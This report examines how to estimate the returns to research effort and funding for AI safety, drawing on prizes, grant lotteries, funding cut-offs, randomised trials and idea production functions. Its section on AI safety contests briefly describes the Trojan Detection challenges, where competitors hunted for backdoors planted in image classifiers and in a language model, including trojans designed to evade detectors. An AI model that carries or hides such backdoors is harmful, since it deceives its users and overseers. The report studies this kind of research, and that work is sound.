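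Epoch AI's and Anthropic's tasks both had a clear score. Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as unusually well suited to automation for that reason, so research that is harder to check may respond quite differently to added effort. For problems with a clear score, a fairer comparison would give human teams and agents the same starting code, the same compute and several budgets, and would count every team's result, including those that found nothing.

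## Prizes and challenges as natural experiments

Experimenters can add only as much effort as they can pay for, whereas a prize can bring hundreds of outsiders to a problem at once, starting on a known date. Researchers can compare progress before and after that date, and use similar problems without a prize to estimate how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

### Comparing the changes

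In a hypothetical example, a sponsor offers a prize for fixing one kind of flaw in AI models but not another. A researcher could then compare the change on the first problem with the change on the second, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

| | Year before | Year after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-hours, prize problem | 5,000 | 12,000 | × 2.4 |
| Researcher-hours, comparison problem | 4,000 | 4,800 | × 1.2 |
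| Flaws fixed, prize problem | 20 | 42 | × 2.1 |
| Flaws fixed, comparison problem | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |

Fixes on the comparison problem grew by half with no prize, perhaps because better models sped up all work of this kind. If fixes on the prize problem had grown at the same rate, researchers would have fixed 30 flaws without the prize, so the prize added 12 fixes rather than the 22 that a before-and-after comparison would give. By the same reasoning, they would have spent 6,000 hours on the problem without the prize. The prize therefore doubled effort and multiplied progress by 1.4, an elasticity of ln 1.4 / ln 2, or about 0.49. Without the comparison problem, the estimate would have been 0.85.

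The central assumption is that the two problems would have followed parallel trends if nobody had offered a prize. Investigators can't observe this, but they can check whether the two moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven. Investigators also have to decide whether "parallel" means gaining the same number of fixes or growing by the same proportion. The prize added 17 fixes under the first definition and 12 under the second.

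The elasticity estimate is also valid only if the prize affected progress solely by adding effort. Contest organisers often supply data, starter code and a scoring system, which help researchers get more done per hour. The estimate would wrongly attribute the resulting progress to the extra hours.

### A century of farm machinery

The closest thing to a randomised prize is the series of contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, which Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011). Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the judges made 1,986 awards. The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, so the economists could test whether entries and patents rose in the categories where it offered more.

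Doubling the prize money in a category raised entries by about 7 per cent. Doubling the number of cash prizes at the same average value raised entries by 23 per cent, while making each prize larger did not raise them. The money covered only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, so inventors were probably competing mainly for the publicity.

From 1856 to 1872, this society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery, on a schedule it had fixed in 1855. The rotation helps separate the effect of the prizes from any tendency to reward categories where invention was already speeding up, because invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year rhythm by coincidence. In those years an extra medal raised the number of patents in a category by 8 per cent and a gold medal by 12 to 16 per cent, while doubling the prize money raised it by less than 1 per cent.

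Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect of the prizes on patents. If the society had been backing fast-moving fields, this estimate should have been too high. The society may instead have favoured lagging fields, which would make the estimate too low. It offered 6 of its 16 gold medals for harvesting machinery, where British farming was well behind American. The rotation also gave inventors longer notice, which could have made the prizes more effective in those years.

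### Publicity, newcomers and rivals

Prizes for finished work can also attract effort. *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) uses the awards at the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851. US patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40 per cent compared with other exhibits, after allowing for earlier trends in each technology. A comparison with technologies that had appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that publicity was an important part of the effect.

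*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) linked 405 prizes to the topics their winners were known for. It matched each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and numbers of scientists. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40 per cent more papers, 33 per cent more citations, 37 per cent more newcomers and 55 per cent more continuing scientists than the matched topics.

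These figures imply that papers per scientist hardly changed, with the estimates ranging from a 2 per cent rise to a 10 per cent fall. But Jin and colleagues count people as working on a topic only when they publish on it, so their measures of effort and results rise together almost automatically. Ten years of matching growth before the prize is good evidence of parallel trends, but it can't rule out that prize committees spotted promising topics before their promise was visible in the data. The paper describes the relation as non-causal.

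More entrants do not always produce a better winner. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on 645 problems from TopCoder, a competitive programming platform. TopCoder split the people working on each problem into separate rooms of up to 20. Room sizes varied partly because some people who signed up never appeared, which made the variation in the number of rivals close to random.

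Each extra competitor lowered the average score by about 5 points, from a mean of 283, probably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. On problems from a single field, which tend to have a standard solution, each extra competitor also lowered the top score, by 5.5 points. But on problems that combined several fields, where nobody knew the best approach in advance, each one raised the top score by 2.2 points, because more attempts gave a better chance of one exceptional answer. Going from 15 competitors to 20 on these problems would add about 11 points to a typical top score of 314, an elasticity of roughly 0.12, though the margin of error is wide. Results were much the same in contests without cash prizes.

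| Study | Measure of effort | Measure of results |
|---|---|---|
| Brunt and colleagues | Contest entries | Patents, and patents that inventors paid to renew |
| Moser and Nicholas | None | US patents |
| Jin and colleagues | Scientists publishing on the topic | Papers and citations |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Competitors in a room | Score on an automated test |

None of these studies recorded the hours or money that competitors spent, and the amount of prize money is a poor substitute for those records. Brunt and colleagues cite the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight, on which 26 teams together spent more than $100 million.

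### The record in AI safety

Organisers of AI safety contests have usually wanted new ideas or new participants, not an estimate of returns. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered awards for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to answer honestly when it knows the answer. Competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge looked for planted backdoors, or trojans, in image classifiers in 2022 and in a language model in 2023.

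| Contest | Prize money offered | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | 99 submissions | 11 third prizes of $5,000 |
| ELK | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner | 197 proposals | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 in all |
| Trojan Detection 2022 | $50,000 | Up to 18 teams on the detection task | Final round pitted detectors against trojans designed to evade them |
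| Trojan Detection 2023 | $30,000 listed for each subtrack | 121 to 188 participants per subtrack | Hidden triggers recovered barely better than by guessing |

No one tracked a similar problem without a prize in the same way, so nobody can say how much of the progress in these contests the prizes caused.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that no submission met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize, which left about $195,000 unspent. The winning entries identified failures but did not fix them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on 6 of the 11 winning tasks recovered in still larger models, without any targeted work. An analyst who measured how fast the failures disappeared after the contest might therefore mistake an effect of model size for an effect of the prize. The examples of inverse scaling that McKenzie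 and colleagues collected from earlier research could serve as a comparison group. If developers fixed the prize-winning failures faster than those, the contest may have helped.

The ELK contest had no numerical score. A proposal could win by surviving every known counterexample, even if the organisers then thought of a new one that defeated it. The Alignment Research Center was pleased with the number and quality of entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. The 197 proposals therefore represented far fewer independent attempts. No prize exceeded $20,000, although the rules allowed $50,000 for an especially promising new idea. A major purpose of the contest was to bring people into the field, and a count of winning proposals omits any later work by those people.

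In the 2023 trojan contest, one part of the score was much easier to improve than the other. Competitors knew the harmful outputs and had to work out which hidden triggers produced them. The organisers ranked entries by the average of two measures, each from 0 to 1. Recall measured how closely the guessed triggers resembled the real ones, and the other measured how reliably the guesses produced the harmful output. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best methods did little better on recall than random sentences similar to known triggers.

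*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a best recall of 0.167, against 0.14 for the random sentences, and 0.987 on the other measure. The ranking score, which averages the two measures, was therefore about 0.58, compared with about 0.08 for the existing methods used as baselines. An analyst using that score would see a sevenfold improvement, although competitors had learned almost nothing about the actual triggers. The wider problem was still difficult a year later. In an October 2024 test described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), detectors for language models scored below 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5.

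*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) set out a contest with prizes for attackers and defenders. Defenders had to build a model that could tell birds from bicycles, or decline to answer, without ever making a confident mistake. The first team to break a defence would receive a small prize, and the team behind the first defence to last 90 days would receive a large one. A defence could last that long because it was strong or because few people attacked it, so the organisers would need to record attackers' hours to tell which.

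Large public red-teaming contests increase the effort that goes into attacks. Like company bounties, they produce counts of successful attacks, which do not show whether anyone made the models safer. Organisers could create a comparison by entering only some of a company's models, then having new attackers test both the entered and withheld models after the company's next round of repairs.

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency contest in which competitors looked for triggers hidden in models that forecast time series. The task resembles the 2023 trojan challenge, but comparing the two contests cannot show what would have happened without one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) is a better example of reporting, although it covers a contest in AI capability, not safety. It reports 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries and a top score of 24 per cent. Entry levels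 were similar to the previous year's, but papers submitted to a separate track rose from 47 to 90, so even within one contest the trend in effort depends on what the organisers count.

### Choice of problems and diverted effort

Prize sponsors, like other funders, may choose problems that look ripe for progress, which makes prizes seem more effective than they are, or problems where work has stalled, which makes prizes seem less effective than they are. Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) may have been a stalled problem, since the Alignment Research Center had found a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of.

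Prizes can also draw people away from other safety work, which biases the estimate and reduces the real benefit. Suppose that in the invented example, researchers would have fixed 18 flaws on the comparison problem but fixed only 15 because some left to compete for the prize. The growth rate without a prize would then have been 1.8 rather than 1.5, and the prize problem would have reached 36 fixes on its own. The prize therefore added 6 fixes there rather than 12, and the field gained only 3 after subtracting the 3 lost on the comparison problem.

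Brunt and colleagues looked for this kind of diversion among Victorian inventors and found that prizes had no detectable effect on the odds of switching between categories. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests. In their working paper, they concluded that diversion could not explain the increase in innovation, but in the abstract of the later article (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they attribute part of the increase to it. They also warn that inventors may have held back patents until their category's turn came.

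Diversion could matter more in AI safety, where the pool of researchers is small. The ELK contest drew 197 proposals, a large number compared with the 277 technical safety researchers in the 2022 headcount. Whether the contest added effort or mainly diverted it depends on how many entrants were new to the field. Some of the most productive people may not enter. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the society's prizes. Well-paid researchers at AI companies may likewise have little reason to enter a contest, in which case the returns to a prize would be a poor guide to the returns to hiring.

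Judges can reward progress that a score would not measure, but their standards may drift. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it judged the two halves of its contest by slightly different standards, a difference that would distort any comparison over time.

Unclaimed prizes often leave no record. If ten prizes produce gains of 30 points on each of three problems and 2 points on each of the other seven, the average gain is 10.4 points, but an analyst who hears only about the three successes will estimate 30. The agricultural society avoided this bias by publishing its prizes in advance and its judges' reports afterwards. In 1877, for example, its judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and an improved machine won it the following year.

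### Drawing the prizes by lot

A sponsor could remove the bias from choosing ripe problems by giving up the final choice:

1. The sponsor publishes a list of 40 eligible safety problems, each with a starting score and a held-out test. All 40 get the same data, starter code and scoring system, so that any difference comes from the prize.
2. A public draw leaves 20 problems without a prize, gives 10 a single prize of $50,000, and gives the other 10 four prizes of $50,000 each.
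3. Researchers report the hours, agent-hours and compute they spend on any of the 40 problems, and what they would otherwise have worked on.
4. After a year, the same evaluators test the best available method for every problem, whether or not its inventors entered the contest. They publish all 40 results, including those for prizes that nobody won.

The sponsor still chooses which problems go on the list, and it can give important ones a higher chance of being drawn, as long as it publishes the odds and analysts adjust for them.

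An experiment can estimate elasticity only if the prizes change effort enough to measure. The larger purse therefore consists of four prizes rather than one bigger prize. If AI researchers responded as inventors in Victorian agriculture did, offering four prizes instead of one would raise entries by about 50 per cent, while quadrupling the value of a single prize would not raise them.

The prizes would cost $2.5 million if all were claimed, about nine times what the ELK contest paid out. Even so, the results would be imprecise. If progress varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points of headroom, the difference between the 20 problems with a prize and the 20 without would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Matching problems on their recent progress before the draw might reduce that to 7. The comparison between the two purse sizes, with only 10 problems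 in each group, would have a margin of about 13 points, too wide to detect anything but a very large effect.

The prizes could still draw researchers away from the problems without prizes, since both sets of problems need some of the same people. The reports in step 3 would show how many hours came from other problems on the list, from safety work elsewhere and from outside the field. The sponsor could also include some problems that need quite different skills, since the prizes are less likely to draw researchers away from those.

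A sponsor unwilling to leave half the problems without prizes could rotate the prizes among all of them, as the agricultural society did, but in random order. Each problem would have a prize one year in three, and analysts could compare that year with the problem's other years. The sponsor should draw each year's problems only when that year begins, so that researchers have less reason to save results for a prize year.

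## Lotteries, funding cut-offs and other comparisons of funded with unfunded research

Prizes reward finished work, but most research money is awarded beforehand as grants, and funders reject many applicants. Comparing the winners with the rejected applicants could overstate the effect of funding, because review panels try to pick the best proposals and the winners might well have achieved more even without the money.

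Review panels vary in how well they predict which research will succeed. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found that among 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference, those with the highest average review scores later gathered more citations than a random draw. Finished papers are probably easier to judge than proposals, though. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of public funding on research output*, found no systematic evidence that panel scores at New Zealand's Marsden Fund predicted later success. Economists rarely know how good a panel is, so they look for cases where something other than merit decided who got the money.

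### Drawing lots

Some funders ask a panel to remove the weak proposals and then draw the winners by lot. As in a randomised experiment, the difference in later output between winners and losers is the effect of an award, provided the funder sticks to the draw and one applicant's award doesn't change what another achieves.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some grants by lottery in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). An award could therefore have cut publications by a third or raised them by 39 per cent. The British Academy has awarded small research grants partly by lot since 2022, which should provide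 more data. Two members of the New Zealand team are helping to analyse the results, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

Panels often fund their favourite proposals outright and draw lots only among those they cannot rank. Such a lottery gives no information about the effect of funding the favourites. This matters little to a funder deciding whether to expand, because extra money would go mostly to the proposals in the lottery.

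### Comparing applicants at a cut-off

Far more funders score their applicants and fund them in order until the money runs out. A regression discontinuity design compares applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The analyst fits

Y = a + τW + b(S − c) + dW(S − c) + error

where Y is later output, S is the score, c is the cut-off, and W is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The terms b and d let output rise with the score at different rates on each side, and τ is the jump at the cut-off. The jump measures the effect of funding if, without any awards, expected output would have changed smoothly across that score. This fails if officials can nudge a promising favourite over the line.

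Noise in the scores makes the assumption more believable. Wang cites a reanalysis of Australian panel scores which found that 59 per cent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding with a different draw of reviewers.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) applied the design to grants for small energy firms. Each competition had about 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, and officials ranked the firms before they knew how many would win. A first-stage award of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later citation-weighted patents by about 250 per cent relative to an average of 12. It also raised employment by 19 per cent and revenue by 15 per cent. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that an award raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent.

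Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The funding cut-off was "fuzzy", because NIH officials sometimes fund an application below it or pass over one above it. With a fuzzy cut-off, analysts estimate the effect of funding by dividing the jump in output at the cut-off by the jump in the chance of funding. A standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, produced about one extra paper over the next five years, a rise of 7 per cent. A postdoctoral fellowship, which costs far less, also produced about one extra paper. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, notes that the fellowship also made recipients more likely to remain active in research.

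### Money that arrives for unrelated reasons

An instrument is anything that changes how much funding a project or field receives but has no other connection with its progress. Researchers estimate the effect of funding by dividing the difference in progress associated with the instrument by the difference in funding. If fields with a lucky budget year received $2 million more than others and produced 0.54 more patents, the estimated effect would be 2.7 patents per $10 million.

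*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses an instrument based on NIH funding rules. About 180 committees, organised by scientific topic, score the applications. The NIH's 27 institutes, mostly organised by disease, then fund their own applications in order of rank until their budgets run out. The same rank can therefore be enough for funding at one institute but not at another. For each combination of disease, scientific topic and year, Azoulay and colleagues took the applications close to the funding cut-off and compared what the area received with what it would have received if half of them had succeeded. If seven out of ten succeeded, for example, the area had a windfall of two grants.

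Their estimate of 2.7 private-sector patents per $10 million accounts for companies cutting their own research in response. Sampat's review gives the figure as 2.3. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a study limited to the funded disease would have missed them.

Windfalls can also show whether the next projects in line are worse than those already funded. When the US stimulus act gave the NIH's heart and lung institute extra money, the institute funded 165 grants that would otherwise have fallen below its cut-off, alongside 458 above it. According to Wang, a 2015 study by Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per dollar. The comparison was too imprecise to show that the groups were equally good, but it gives no sign of a steep fall in returns just below the cut-off.

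Extra funding for a problem helps only if researchers will move to it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH calls for research on specific topics to estimate what it takes to redirect scientists. According to a draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits those figures but still describes the switching costs as large. It adds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset these costs.

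### Why the effects differ so much

| Study | Added funding | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | One grant, by lottery | Publications × 0.95 (0.67 to 1.39) |
| Jacob and Lefgren | About $1.7 million to a scientist | 7% more publications |
| Howell, first stage | Up to $150,000 to a firm | 250% more citation-weighted patents |
| Howell, second stage | Up to $1 million to a firm | 100% more citation-weighted patents |
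| Azoulay and colleagues | $10 million to a research area | 2.7 more private-sector patents |

Much of the variation probably comes from whether rejected applicants could find other money. A young energy firm that misses a grant may have no other source, while an established scientist can often apply elsewhere. Howell found larger effects among young firms, and each earlier award a firm had won reduced the effect on patents by 20 per cent. Jacob and Lefgren warned that their estimates were probably too low because some rejected applicants found other funding. Santoleri et al. found that small European firms given a seal of quality but no money did no better afterwards, so the money seems to matter more than the prestige.

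The losers' other funding also affects the estimated elasticity. Suppose winning raises a team's output by 10 per cent. An analyst who assumes that the grant doubled the team's effort will calculate an elasticity of 0.14. If the losers replaced most of the money and the winners' effort was only 25 per cent higher than theirs, the elasticity is 0.43. A study therefore needs to record the total effort of both groups, including work that other funders paid for.

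The choice of outcome can even determine whether funding appears to raise or lower researchers' productivity. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of Howell's research, reports that university researchers who lost federal funding published less and were about half as likely to found a high-tech company. But they were twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, partly because private funders stepped in and wanted to own the results.

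Howell's two stages funded different sets of firms, so their results aren't two points on the same response curve. At face value, the smaller award added about 30 citation-weighted patents for $150,000 and the larger one 20 for $1 million, a tenth as many per dollar. But almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. The second stage also had too few applicants for a cut-off design, so Howell compared winners and losers without adjusting for rank, which probably overstates the larger award's effect.

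The effect of funding also depends on programme rules. In US Air Force competitions where firms could propose any technology, winning increased patents, venture funding and military adoption, while winning a competition on a narrowly specified topic had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

Finally, researchers differ greatly in productivity. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) analysed a survey that asked US professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding. Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers to infer how productive each professor expected to be. Within a broad field, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th, and reallocating the same money and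 time could raise total output by about 160 per cent. They call these figures plausible upper bounds, since the choices were hypothetical. Their model also assumes that doubling a professor's funding and research time doubles output, so it cannot be used to test whether returns diminish. But if the true spread is even a fraction of their estimate, the effect of a grant programme will depend heavily on which researchers are near its cut-off.

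### AI safety fellowships, grant calls and compute

AI safety funders have barely used these designs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* audited 17 fellowships and courses and found none that had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The programmes rely mostly on surveys of the people they accepted. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, for example, 10 per cent of alumni of the research fellowship MATS said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months. MATS warns that a later survey, with 123 respondents, was voluntary and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

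MATS has much of what a better study would need. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and describes application data from five cohorts and records of alumni publications. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the size of a cohort as about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

MATS applicants needed a composite score above a cut-off to reach the final stage, but crossing it gave them only a chance of a place, which weakens a regression discontinuity design. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked about 19 per cent of those who advanced in the ordinary way. If at most 19 per cent of the people just above the cut-off became fellows, the jump in later output there would be at most 19 per cent of the fellowship's true effect. Detecting it would take about 28 times as many applicants as it would if everyone above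 the cut-off became a fellow.

It is more promising to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they turned away. With 100 mentors, that would give up to 100 pairs per cohort. The analyst would still have to adjust for rank, because mentors presumably put the stronger candidate first.

The investigator should follow every rejected applicant, not only those who apply again. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* covers more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes. Among applicants near the funding cut-off, those rejected at first seemed to have more citation impact when they reapplied than those accepted at first, probably because rejected applicants were more likely to reapply if their work had gone well in the meantime. Public records of papers and jobs avoid this problem and don't depend on rejected applicants answering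 a survey.

Government funders often rank proposals and run out of money partway down the list, so their grant calls could support the same kind of study if officials kept the scores of unfunded proposals. But Myers's results suggest that a new call will mainly attract people already working on similar topics. In the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. Estimates from a first call would therefore describe a small pool of specialists rather than the larger field that years of funding might build.

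Safety research has also had at least one large funding shock. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, some safety researchers lost promised money because of events at a cryptocurrency exchange rather than their own results. An analyst could compare grantees who had already been paid with those still waiting. The comparison would be valid only if payment dates were unrelated to projects' prospects, and the analyst would have to account for other funders who stepped in.

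Compute grants allow an even simpler design, because a funder can vary the amount. It could accept 200 projects and draw lots to give half of them 5,000 GPU-hours each and the other half 10,000. Every project would receive some compute, so fewer would drop out or look for it elsewhere, and comparing the two groups would directly estimate the return to doubling compute. At $3 per GPU-hour, the grants would cost $4.5 million, much of which the funder might have spent anyway.

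### How many grants a study needs

The usual rule for the number of grants in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome between applicants. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.

A cut-off study needs more applicants than a lottery, because it has to predict output at the end of each fitted line, where the line is least certain. If scores are evenly spread, it needs about four times as many.

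| Effect, in standard deviations | Lottery, per group | Cut-off study, each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 100 |

With 88 researchers, the New Zealand study could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, even if winners and losers had been equal in number. If MATS filled 80 of its 120 places outright and drew lots for the other 40 among the next 80 candidates, each cohort would add 40 people to each group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take ten cohorts. A larger effect, such as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of people working in AI safety two years later, would need only about 100 people per group, or three cohorts.

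These sample sizes need to be larger if rejected applicants do similar work anyway. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24 per cent of fellows said that without the programme they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent said they might have done it with one. If half of the rejected applicants found an equally good alternative, the measured effect would halve and the study would need four times as many people.

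Heavy-tailed output makes the effect of funding even harder to estimate. Suppose each person in two groups of 100 produces one unit of useful research, except for one person who produces 200. That person's group averages about three times as much as the other, even if funding had no effect. If output followed a log-normal distribution and varied as widely as Bertolotti and colleagues' productivity estimates, detecting a 20 per cent rise in average output would take about 3,900 people per group. Analysing the logarithm of output would reduce this to about 1,100. Adjusting for output before the grant would roughly halve that number if earlier and later output had a correlation of 0.7.

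But the logarithm gives little weight to rare breakthroughs, which may be the main reason to fund the research. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that citations varied significantly more among projects from an Austrian lottery for risky ideas than among conventionally funded ones. A funder of such work may care more about how often projects are exceptional than about how the typical project performs, and that frequency is even harder to estimate.

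Safety researchers also share much of what they make. Suppose that two similar teams would each have fixed 8 flaws without funding. One wins a grant, fixes 12 and publishes its tools, which the other uses to fix 10. The comparison shows a gain of 2, but the grant added 6. If the winner instead hired away the loser's best engineer, the comparison would overstate the grant's effect. Assigning grants to whole topics instead of teams keeps more of these effects within one group, but a field may have only a few dozen topics to assign.

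These comparisons take time. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what it would take to test lotteries against ordinary panel decisions at a large British health funder. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect on patients of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 264 funded projects and 1,320 applications. Allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results would come in about year 17. They guess that running the trial could cost about £1 million, on top of grants the funder would make anyway. In AI safety, models and problems would have changed many times before such a trial finished, so funders would need outcomes they can measure within a year or two.

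### Randomising researchers' time and tools

Randomising tasks instead of grants gives faster answers. In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers mostly cancelled out. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which alumni estimate how much a fellowship sped up their work.

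METR repeated the trial with newer tools and more developers, and published an update in February 2026. Returning developers finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were 4 per cent faster. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This problem is less likely to affect trials of extra resources if the comparison group keeps its usual tools.

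A safety laboratory could ask 30 researchers to list 20 tasks each, such as reproducing a result or building a test for deception. A random draw would give half the tasks the usual compute and the other half four times as much. Reviewers who did not know which tasks had extra compute would judge the quality of the work. With 300 tasks in each group, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations on completion time or quality. If tasks averaged four hours at $150 an hour, the researchers' time would cost $360,000. That is more than comparable trials with AI agents would cost, but the results would apply to human researchers.

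The tasks must be separate enough that extra compute on one does not help with another. Researchers should also list the tasks before the draw and not be allowed to withdraw any afterwards. Longer projects would need a different unit, perhaps the month, with each researcher getting extra compute or freedom from other duties in randomly chosen months. However, an idea from one of those months might only produce results in a later, ordinary month, and the results would then be counted towards the wrong month.

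## Estimating research productivity from historical data

Lotteries and trials produce new data, but slowly. Economists can get estimates more quickly and cheaply by fitting an equation to records of past research, but the results depend on choosing the right equation and measuring every important input.

### The idea production function

Most of this work uses an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of research progress from research inputs and the stock of past progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways to fit a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

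growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the progress made so far, such as the efficiency of a computer program, and I is current research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to effort, and it is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A grows.

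If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, doubling effort makes A grow 32 per cent faster at first. But each time A doubles, the same effort makes it grow 29 per cent more slowly, so the boost to growth fades. If effort is twice as large at every date, A eventually reaches and stays at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have had, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Here r is 0.8, so A ends up 74 per cent higher.

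An experiment lasting a few months would mostly measure λ, but a funder planning for decades needs to know r, which can be very different. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the experiment would measure the same immediate effect, but r would be 4 and doubling effort would eventually multiply A by 16.

The equation suits quantities that can keep growing by a constant percentage. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of progress for which steady percentage growth in effort should eventually produce steady percentage growth in A. For safety, the cost of defeating a safeguard could qualify, but an analyst would first have to convert a score capped at 100 per cent to something like the ratio of passes to failures.

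### Chips, crops and the US economy

The best-known application is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; journal version 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

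"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and around 10 per cent a year for the average company in a large sample. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the growth in effort, since the growth rate of economic productivity has fallen by less than half.

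Extra effort can still achieve a lot when research productivity is falling. Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. For the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, for an r of 0.27. On this rough measure, doubling effort produced far more progress in chips than in the economy overall, although research productivity fell steeply in both.

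The fall in research productivity also depends on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as a constant number of ideas, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If the number of transistors doubles every two years for 40 years, the number added by each doubling rises about a millionfold. The number added per researcher rises over 50,000-fold, even with 18 times as many researchers.

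### Four ways to fit the equation

The calculation of r for chips used what Erdil and colleagues call the naive method, which divides the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort. This method works when progress and effort have both grown steadily for a long time. In a newer field it can be very inaccurate, because some progress would have happened even if effort had never grown. If effort stayed constant while A kept rising, the naive r would be infinite.

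Linear regression takes the logarithm of the equation, which turns it into a straight-line relation:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ + λ log I − β log A + error

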